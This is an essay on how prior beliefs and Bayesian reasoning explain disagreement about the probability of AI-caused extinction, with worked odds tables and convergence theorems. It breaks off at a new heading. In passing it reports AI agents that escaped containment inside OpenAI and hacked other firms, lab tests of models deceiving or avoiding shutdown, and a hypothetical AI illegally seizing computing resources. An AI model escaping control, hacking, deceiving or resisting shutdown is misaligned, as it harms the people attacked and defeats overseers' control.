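# How prior beliefs shape views on AI risk, and whether people can find and correct their own

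## What a prior is and why it matters for estimates of AI risk

A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The term comes from probability theory and is often used in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. People who follow the same news about AI put the chance of such a disaster anywhere from near zero to near certainty. No such disaster has ever happened, so nobody can check their estimates against a record. One explanation for the disagreement is that people start from different assumptions about how the world works, and the evidence so far is too weak to override them.

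The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger's own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both posts and called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

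Critics asked what the 10% was based on. Gold (2026), a software engineer, wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold described such figures as personal degrees of belief "built mostly from priors and judgment". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called them "a hunch with a percent sign", and the economist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), wondered what a sensible estimate would look like. Some people who give estimates concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

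### What the estimates measure

These numbers are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke of the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in probability and AI. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity. Usage varies. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity, while other people count any outcome in which humans lose control over society.

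At the low end of published estimates, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects in September 2026 that he considers the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has put it between one in five and one in three, which Pinker thinks is far too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over the pace of its work, gave 70% that year. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

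Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger once put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80% (Wright, 2026, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*). That is consistent with his September 2026 post, because "more than 10%" is a minimum, applies only to the next ten years, and covers only the death of everyone. Wording also affects survey answers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but the typical answer was 10% when the question specified that humans lose control of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). The second probability ought to be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome.

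Different definitions do not explain the whole gap, however. Lambert praised Hubinger for being clear that he meant killing all humans, so they were talking about the same outcome. Hubinger still thought it a serious possibility, while Lambert thought it hardly worth mentioning.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how a probability should change in response to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, since there is a 25% chance for the claim and 75% against. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

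posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability a person gives a claim after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* also calls the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. In a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Although the positive result triples the odds of sickness, the patient is still more likely to be healthy because sickness was uncommon to begin with.

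Two people might start with estimates of AI risk of 25% and 0.1%, roughly the typical estimates of the concerned and skeptical groups in a debate study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Both see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior if the ratio is 3 | Posterior if the ratio is 333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 50% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.3% | 25% |

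With a ratio of 3, the first person's probability of catastrophe rises from 25% to 50%, and the second's rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Both have multiplied their odds by three, as the rule requires, though an onlooker might think the second person stubborn. To reach the 25% where the first person began, the second would need evidence with a ratio of 333. Even an observation that was certain to occur if AI were going to cause a catastrophe would have to have only a 0.3% chance of occurring otherwise.

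Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change an estimate, however striking it is. The fame of Coxon's post probably has a ratio close to 1. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's very similar resignation post at OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and attributes part of the difference in views to timing, because the American public had already turned against data centers by September 2026. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is weak evidence of whether the warning is true.

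The rule also makes Gold's complaint more precise. A published p(doom) is a posterior, because its holder has already taken some evidence into account, and it becomes the prior for whatever evidence comes next. Readers can't tell from the number alone how much of it came from evidence. A person at 10% might have started there and learned nothing informative since, or might have started at 1%, odds of 1 to 99, and then met evidence with a combined ratio of 11, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Gold in effect assumes something like the first history. Checking that assumption requires asking what evidence there is and how strongly it bears on the claim.

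### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence about a kind of event consists of cases in which it happened and cases in which it could have happened but did not. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. No such records exist for extinction by AI, and none ever will, because nobody would survive to keep them.

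People can count the losses from smaller AI disasters as they occur, and these may be informative about larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

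The lack of any catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of safety, because most people who worry about AI risk had not expected one by now. Hubinger, for example, called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online; his concern was with future systems that improve themselves. Suppose there was a 99% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe if AI is going to cause one this century, and a 100% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99, and a person who put the risk at 25% should lower it to about 24.8%.

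The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of observations and arguments that bear on whether a catastrophe will happen but are not instances of one. Much of it concerns trends in capability. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last and that there is no compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. Some of the evidence is theoretical. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that AI systems smarter than humans are very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would therefore be lethal. Other evidence comes from the behavior of existing models and from analogies, for instance with the industrial revolution or with species that humans drove extinct.

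Indirect evidence can support a good estimate when people agree on how it connects to the event. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) contrast this case with AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance and no comparable theory exists. The Cosmos Institute essay makes much the same objection, that researchers can measure how often AI models deceive in a laboratory but have no tested way to convert that rate into a probability of extinction.

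Gold goes further and says that Hubinger's number has "no evidence behind it", but that does not follow. An observation is evidence if it is more probable on one view than on the other, even if nobody can calculate how much more probable. But each person has to estimate that likelihood ratio by judgment, and judgments differ. In July 2026, AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name came out, list the incident among developments that bear on the book's warning. Lambert thought agents of this kind were attempting the task they had been given, using skills nobody knew they had, and blamed the laboratories for weak security and poor monitoring. On the first reading, the hack raises the probability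 of extinction, while on Lambert's it is a reason to worry about cyberattacks and barely changes that probability.

There is no agreed method for producing low estimates either. Lambert's "so low" rests on judgment as much as Hubinger's 10% does, and so does refusing to worry without giving a number. Partly for this reason, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends tools for expressing uncertainty other than a single probability.

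### Two meanings of "prior"

In arguments about AI, "prior" often means something looser than a starting probability. The Cosmos Institute essay praises researchers who "formed strong priors about scaling laws", where "priors" refers to the general belief that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data. It is clearer to keep "prior" for the probability and call such a general belief a background assumption.

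A background assumption can affect both a person's prior and how they weigh new evidence. Someone who believes that the world changes slowly will probably give a low prior to an AI catastrophe this century. The same belief may lead them to expect a sudden jump in AI capability to level off soon, and so to give it a likelihood ratio near 1. Two people with the same prior could even reach different estimates from the same news, because their background assumptions lead them to different likelihood ratios.

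Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters are good at updating on evidence, but that there is little evidence about AI catastrophe that could change anyone's mind. They therefore suspect that forecasts mostly reflect "the priors with which people enter the community". Other explanations are possible. People inside AI companies see models that the public does not, which might justify more alarm. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in September 2026 that the more senior employees are generally the more concerned. This could be because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to join and stay. Critics suspect a financial motive, as Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. The first question is therefore how much of the disagreement priors and background assumptions explain after accounting for differences in definitions, information and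 incentives.

The second question is whether people can find their own starting assumptions and correct them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes his own case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, though he knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him. He writes that part of him had resisted looking into the matter because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. When he started reading, he concluded that his old objections were the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He remained very uncertain about the risk itself.

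## When evidence overrides a prior and when it cannot

People who start from different priors can still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. Statisticians call this the washing out of priors. Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 25% and another gives it 0.1%. Both then see a series of independent observations, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

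| Observations | Combined likelihood ratio | Person who began at 25% | Person who began at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 243 | 98.8% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.99% | 98.3% |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of 333 in every row because both people multiply their odds by the same ratios. Their probabilities converge only because the evidence eventually brings both close to certainty. The gap between their probabilities first grows, reaching 79 percentage points after five observations, so a widening disagreement does not show that either person is reasoning badly.

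Ten independent observations of this strength would settle most arguments. Whether evidence could also settle arguments about AI risk depends on the conditions under which enough evidence makes people's priors stop mattering. Mathematicians have worked out these conditions in some detail.

### The convergence theorems

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarizes the result that a person who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the observations are informative. Two people who see the same observations will therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they began. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an early version of this result in 1954. The standard setting assumes that everyone knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. For example, someone drawing balls from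 an urn might know that either 70% or 30% of them are red, and only have to find out which.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem about predictions. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, and each has a probability for everything that could happen in it. If they agree about which events have a probability of zero, each is certain that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the rest of the stream will approach zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two people give to any one event.

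QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, has a simulation that gives an idea of the pace. A skeptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, while the true figure is 65%. After 600 flips the skeptic gives the next flip a 63.5% chance of heads and the optimist gives it 64.7%. Yet the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. There is still a question about the coin's future on which they differ by 23 percentage points, namely whether its long-run share of heads will exceed a particular value near 64%. (Strictly speaking, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias.)

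Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for hypotheses written in a formal logical language. It requires that any two possible worlds in which different things are true also differ in some observation that people will eventually make.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, treat all three as classic results but argue that people read too much into them. One problem is that the results require people to agree about what is possible. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Someone at zero and someone at one in a million therefore cannot converge, even though two people at 1% and 99% can. Nielsen and Stewart see no principle of rationality that would make people assign zero to the same possibilities. Few participants in the AI debate would give catastrophe a probability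 of exactly zero, but a person who has never thought of some route to catastrophe is in much the same position regarding that route.

The theorems also require evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. In Nielsen and Stewart's statement of Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, the evidence must eventually settle every question of interest. This requirement is hard to meet for human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it, and no number of safe years could prove that it will never happen.

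Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *Essays on Learning and Induction* puts the result in terms of what Bayesian reasoners are certain of: each is certain that joint inquiry will resolve their disagreement. That certainty comes from their own priors, which might be wrong. The theorems also set no deadline. Two people could satisfy every condition and still be far apart after a lifetime of shared evidence. (Aumann's agreement theorem, which concerns people who share a prior but have different information, is a separate result.)

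### Catastrophe-free years as evidence

The most obvious shared evidence about AI risk is that no catastrophe has happened. Its weight depends on how probable that is under each view. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if a pessimistic view is right, and a 0.01% chance if an optimistic view is right. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99% under the pessimistic view and 99.99% under the optimistic one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.9999, so each such year multiplies the odds of the pessimistic view against the optimistic one by about 0.9901.

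After about 70 quiet years, the odds of the dangerous model have halved. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally probable would now give the dangerous one about 33%. That is a small change, given that the dangerous model implied slightly more than a 50% chance of a catastrophe within those 70 years. With no other evidence, it would take more than 580 quiet years to lower a person's confidence in the dangerous model from 25% to 0.1%.

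Quiet years are much stronger evidence against a view that predicts disaster soon. If the chance of catastrophe under the dangerous model were 50% each year, seven quiet years would cut that model's odds by a factor of 128.

All of this assumes the danger is already present. If it begins only once AI passes some level of capability, the dangerous and safe models give the same probability to every quiet year before then. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the record so far doesn't favor either model. Hubinger's worry about future self-improving systems is roughly of this kind.

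The threshold might well be real, but a person who never says where it lies can explain away any number of years without a catastrophe by moving it upward. If they name the level in advance, the years after AI reaches it count as evidence. Someone who expected an even chance of catastrophe in each of those years would have to give up most of that view after seven years without one.

Researchers also dispute whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. Anyone who checks the historical record will find that their own species has not gone extinct, however high the risk was. Some researchers infer that the record makes such risks look smaller than they are, an effect they call the anthropic shadow. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. Even if he is right, a quiet year is only as strong as evidence as the calculation above implies,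 which is very weak for a slow or delayed danger.

### How shared evidence can drive people apart

So far both people have agreed on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. When they disagree about that, the same event can move them in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Omar both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and then an AI system causes a serious accident that engineers contain. Ruth raises her estimate because she thinks such accidents happen mostly when developers cannot control their systems. Omar lowers his because he thinks they frighten governments and companies into taking precautions, so a world that avoids catastrophe will probably have had a few.

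| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an accident if a catastrophe is coming | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of such an accident if it is not | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.5 |
| Posterior | 43% | 11% |

Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still move further apart. Nielsen and Stewart call it polarization when the evidence lowers the lower of the two people's probabilities and raises the higher one. They show that this happens exactly when the person with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher probability has a ratio above 1. The result covers any finite body of evidence, because a person can treat everything they have learned as one observation.

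Psychologists long took this kind of divergence as a sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two made-up studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side came away more confident in its original opinion. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that careful reasoners could do the same, even if they agreed completely about how studies get their results.

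In their model, 90% of studies support the right answer if the expert consensus is correct. If the consensus is wrong, the researchers' bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way. A pair of conflicting studies is therefore a sign that the consensus is wrong. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. When she reads two conflicting studies, she takes them as evidence that the experts are mistaken, and her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite opinions, and his confidence that the death penalty deters crime falls from 20% to about 12%.

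Alice and Bob diverge because they have different priors about expert opinion, which affect how they read the studies. Jern and colleagues prove that divergence is impossible without a factor of this kind, besides the hypothesis itself. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and both people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Even with such a factor, beliefs diverged in only about 5% to 12% of trials when Jern and colleagues filled their models with randomly chosen probabilities. They do not claim that the participants in the 1979 experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob. Their result shows that divergence alone is not evidence of irrationality, but it does not establish how often real divergence is rational.

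One of the studies they discuss resembles the case of Ruth and Omar. In 1991 Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns to occur and looked at whether the safeguards worked, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign that the plant was unsafe. The experiment did not test this explanation against simple bias.

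People who agree about a claim may have an underlying disagreement that later evidence exposes. Nielsen and Stewart give an example that works for any uncertain event, such as an election. One person gives a candidate a 10% chance of winning and another gives 90%. Before a fair coin is tossed, both are asked for the probability that the toss and the election will "match", meaning heads and a win or tails and a loss. Both answer 50%. The coin lands heads, and their answers become 10% and 90%. If it had landed tails, they would have been just as far apart, with the numbers swapped. Two people with the same p(doom) could likewise hold it for different reasons, and their estimates could diverge after the next piece of news.

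Acemoglu and colleagues study what happens when people are slightly unsure what the evidence means. In their example, a university president deciding whether to promote a candidate has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there by the candidate would impress her and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard. Past some point, more evidence of the same type changes her view of the source instead of raising her opinion of the candidate.

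Their main theorem is that even a tiny amount of this kind of doubt can prevent agreement. In any standard model where two people would converge, adding some arbitrarily small uncertainty about the evidence can make both nearly certain that their final beliefs will differ significantly. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other to miss it. Their beliefs may even stay close for a long period before separating again. But agreement is robust if people treat extreme possibilities about what the evidence means as vanishingly rare, and fragile if they give those possibilities appreciable probability.

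The same paper distinguishes agreement about future observations, which is the subject of Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, from agreement about the underlying state that produces them. The people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model come to agree about future observations but still disagree about the underlying state. Two AI researchers might likewise come to make identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and safety test results, yet still disagree about what those results imply for systems much more capable than humans.

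### The argument that the probability depends on the framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that the available data cannot give AI catastrophe a single correct probability, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework produces roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical in this sense because observations of orbits lead everyone to a similar estimate.

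In this argument, a framework is like a programming language. An idea that takes one line in one language might take a hundred in another. In algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures complexity by the length of programs, a theory's prior falls as the program that expresses it gets longer, halving with each extra binary digit (bit). People will therefore give misaligned AI a higher prior the more easily their framework can describe it. The essay's examples are Yudkowsky, who treats advanced AI as an incoming asteroid, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

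The author calls the next step evidential screening. The history of AI so far fits a model that ends in disaster about as well as one in which all goes well, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and the priors decide which model seems more likely. Averaging over many models does not solve this, according to the essay, because changing the framework changes the weight of whole groups of models at once. Suppose one group gives catastrophe a 90% chance and another gives it 1%, and each of two frameworks favors a different group by ten bits, a factor of 1,024. The average is then about 90% in one framework and about 1.1% in the other.

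The author adds a second mechanism, differential screening, which describes Ruth and Omar's situation. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, people using one framework see this as a sign that AI capabilities are growing faster than our control over them, while people using another see it as a useful warning to regulators. The disagreement between them then rises and falls at random and may not shrink over time.

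The essay's two example frameworks are not rival predictions about AI, as its author concedes in footnotes. Bostrom's paper takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and calculates when to build superintelligence for values from 1% to 99%. Yudkowsky could accept any of those calculations and still say that the true probability is near the top of that range. Their dispute is partly over what to do at a given level of risk, so it cannot support the essay's assumption that two opposed predictive models fit the same data equally well.

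The assumption is a strong one, because two views can both fit the data even if the data was more likely under one of them. If one view implied beforehand an 80% chance that AI systems would try to avoid being shut down in tests, and another implied 40%, both are compatible with the result, but the likelihood ratio is 2. Ten independent observations like that have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to cancel a ten-bit advantage. The ratio is 1 only if what happened was equally likely under both views. That might be true of some pairs of views, especially if they differ only about what happens above a certain level of capability. Others lead to different predictions about how smoothly capabilities grow, whether training produces the intended goals or how governments respond to accidents.

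The essay also overstates what screening would imply when it claims that even "a thousand years of safe AI" would leave the priors untouched. At the annual risks used earlier, 1% and 0.01%, a thousand safe years would cut the odds of the dangerous model by a factor of about 21,000. Someone who began 99% sure of that model would end less than 0.5% sure. The claim holds only if the danger would not begin within the thousand years.

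The two mechanisms are also in tension. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nobody's view, so it cannot push people apart. Evidence that does push them apart must be more probable under some of the detailed models than under others, so it is also evidence about those models. In the security flaws example, Ruth's and Omar's sides disagree about whether warnings lead to regulation. They can wait and see whether governments regulate. The outcome would be evidence about which side had been reading such warnings correctly, and the next warning would divide them less.

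Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can establish that such a loss is permanent, because humanity might always recover later, and the essay proves that any usable test for it must misclassify some possible futures. This is a fair objection to giving a precise probability of catastrophe under that definition. It doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, because that question will have a definite answer by then.

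These objections leave a more modest claim, that background assumptions influence which theories a person finds simple, that simple theories tend to get higher priors, and that the evidence so far may be too weak to correct for this. The mathematics limits how far two frameworks can differ, but the limit is very loose. Even a hundred bits, about the length of a short phrase, would allow odds to differ by a factor of more than 10^30. The essay doesn't answer the empirical question of how far the frameworks people actually use differ.

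### Everyday knowledge as evidence

A reader of the essay replied that the evidence is already plentiful. Intelligent aliens whose planet had never suffered an impact could still see a moon-sized meteor approaching and work out from physics that it would kill them. People likewise know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics, which both sides draw on when they argue about AI. The reader thought an ideal reasoner could use this knowledge to override any prior about AI catastrophe, if necessary by simulating a million civilizations that build superintelligence.

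The reply draws on the idea that strong evidence is common in ordinary life. Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best about one to a million, yet after hearing him say so, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license has that name on it. Hearing the name therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. A low prior is not a great obstacle when the right evidence exists. Moving from the 0.1% prior in the table at the beginning of this section to even odds takes a ratio of only 999.

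Xu's example works because people are usually reliable about their own names. No source has a comparable record on the consequences of superintelligence. Hearing the same person repeat a claim would add little, because someone who lied to one person would probably lie to the next.

The essay's author answered that the aliens have an agreed mechanism and people arguing about AI don't. Even a lot of data can't settle a dispute between theories that predict all of it equally well, and more computing power can't supply the data that would. This is a good answer to the claim that people know a lot, but it is less convincing against the simulation. If everyone accepts the same physics and the same facts about how AI systems work, those facts largely determine what would happen if someone built a particular system. If two people accept all of them and expect opposite outcomes, at least one has made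 a mistake in working out the consequences. Their disagreement would come partly from unfinished reasoning, so more thinking could reduce it without any new observation.

That helps an ideal reasoner more than it helps anyone else. No human can simulate a civilization, and even an ideal simulation would need information about which systems people will build and who will control them. The aliens' problem is simple enough to solve on paper, but people who reason about AI have to choose a few considerations out of thousands, and their background assumptions influence which ones they choose.

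### What this means for human reasoners

Bayes' rule, as the theorems use it, describes a reasoner who instantly sees everything that follows from their beliefs. People don't reason this way, so a good argument can change someone's estimate without any new facts, by connecting facts they had never put together. When someone says a disagreement comes down to priors, they could mean different starting probabilities, evidence that one side has but forgot to mention, or an argument that one side hasn't thought through.

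One objection to explaining disagreements by priors at all is that enough evidence should override them. In an online exchange about AI risk, one participant suggested that optimists start from the observation that new technology usually works as intended, and pessimists from the observation that its inventors rarely foresee the long-term effects. Another participant was skeptical, arguing that both sides had plenty of information and would probably have converged if they had been using it well. He thought that people like to blame priors because it spares them the work of finding out why others disagree.

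He was too optimistic about convergence, since people who share plenty of information can rationally keep disagreeing or come to disagree more. But he had a point about the excuse. The suggested starting points are generalizations from history, and people can check them by looking at how often important technologies have failed to do what their makers intended, and how serious the results were. In most cases, such a belief is a posterior from earlier evidence and is open to the same questions as any other conclusion, although calling it a prior makes it sound like something a person simply has.

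The participant who had made the suggestion replied that priors were only part of his explanation, and that "differences in underlying worldviews" described it better. He added that arguments about how AI systems learn had already lowered his own estimate of the risk. A prior that can be changed by argument does not explain why the two sides still disagreed, or at least not fully.

People also change their minds in ways that standard Bayesian theory rules out. Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their own future rational opinion. They can expect their opinion to change, but not in a particular direction. Real people can often predict the direction. Someone might know in advance that a year spent among AI safety researchers would raise their p(doom), or that a year at a skeptical economics department would lower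 it. Under the standard theory, they should either adjust their estimate today or expect the change to be irrational. Dorst rejects that theory and argues that predictable shifts can be rational. Whether or not these shifts are rational, Jern and colleagues' account of divergence does not cover them, because it assumes standard Bayesian reasoners.

The most practical remedy in the LessWrong essay is for rival camps to agree on precursors, meaning observable events that would have to come before a catastrophe. One of its examples is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Besides accepting that this would happen first, both sides have to agree beforehand on which way it should move their estimates, or they will end up like Ruth and Omar. Agreeing on the size of the change would be better still. If both sides gave such an event a likelihood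 ratio of 10, someone at 25% would go to 77%, and someone at 0.1% would go to only 1%. After three such independent events, they would be at 99.7% and 50%.

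## Whether learning where a prior came from should change it

People can sometimes say where a prior came from, such as a parent, a teacher or a group of friends. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether that history is a reason to change the prior, because the rule takes the prior as given.

*Priors and Prejudice* (MathiasKB, 2024) raises the question with a thought experiment about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good and has many members who worry about AI. The movement's early influences came from the rationalist community. MathiasKB imagines a movement with the same aims and methods whose early influences were socialists, such as the Fabian Society. Its members, the Effective Samaritans, begin by reading every randomized trial of a charity, then start to wonder whether trials miss the largest opportunities, and end up funding labor unions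 in developing countries. MathiasKB, who grew up on free-market economists, would rather fund charter cities, new cities with their own laws and institutions. When the two sides argue, each points to a historical success (Scandinavia for the Samaritans, China's special economic zones for MathiasKB) and distrusts the other side's historians. Each also explains past failures by saying that nobody has tried the real thing.

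If careful reasoning leads a movement with socialist founders to support unions and one with free-market founders to support charter cities, then members of either movement learn little from the agreement of careful people around them. Those people would have agreed whether or not the view was right, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the Samaritans are imaginary, and MathiasKB stipulates that they reason as well as their real counterparts. Members of a real movement with socialist founders might have changed their minds about unions. The thought experiment shows what would follow if a movement's conclusions depended on its founders, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

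MathiasKB's other example is closer to evidence. Competitive players of the video game StarCraft practice one of three factions almost exclusively and fill forums with statistics meant to show that their own faction is the weakest. The few who switch usually decide that their new faction is the hardest to play, while those who play a random faction each time mostly rate the three about equal. MathiasKB took up the Terran faction at age 12 and still believes it was the weakest, but accepts that picking another faction would have led to a different belief. Switching works as a rough experiment because a player's opinion usually changes when the faction does. Few people switch social circles to test whether their opinion of AI changes, although surveys can show whether opinions and social circles are correlated.

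The essay's remedy is for both movements to fund whatever randomized trials support, which lets them cooperate even though their priors differ. Nobody can run a randomized trial of superintelligence, so people who disagree about AI risk have to address their priors directly.

Two hypothetical twins, Maya and Leo, both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10% when they start university. A housing lottery places Maya with members of an AI safety group and Leo with students who consider AI risk science fiction. Four years later, Maya's estimate is 50% and Leo's is about 1%.

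### Aumann's agreement theorem

If the twins differ only because they have learned different things, a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976 implies that they cannot agree to disagree. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have not told each other their evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

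Suppose Maya's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and Leo's has a ratio of 1/9, which lowers his odds from 1:9 to 1:81. Suppose too that their evidence is independent, given whether a catastrophe is coming. When Leo tells Maya his estimate, she can infer the ratio of 1/9 because she knows he started at 10%. She multiplies her own odds by that ratio and returns to 1:9. Leo does the same with her estimate, and both end at 10%.

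The general proof starts with C, everything that is common knowledge between the twins. C is consistent with Maya having seen any of several things, but her posterior is 50% in each case, because that number is itself common knowledge. The probability of catastrophe given C alone must therefore be 50%. The same reasoning applied to Leo gives 1%. But the twins share a prior, so this probability must be the same for both, and their posteriors cannot differ.

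The result requires a shared prior. If Leo might have started at 1% and learned nothing since, Maya can't infer any evidence from his estimate. Given a shared prior, though, the result holds under many changes to the other assumptions, and *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a review of this literature, treats it as robust.

The economist Robin Hanson offers a practical test in his blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Maya predicts that Leo's estimate next week will be lower than hers, and tells him so. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Leo will take the warning into account, and Maya should then have no reason to expect a gap in either direction. People easily fail this test, both in the laboratory and in ordinary life. Lambert, for example, knew Hubinger's estimate and still disagreed with it. Either people who disagree in this way have different priors, which sounds like the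 more innocent explanation, or at least one of them is not reasoning as the theorem assumes.

### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

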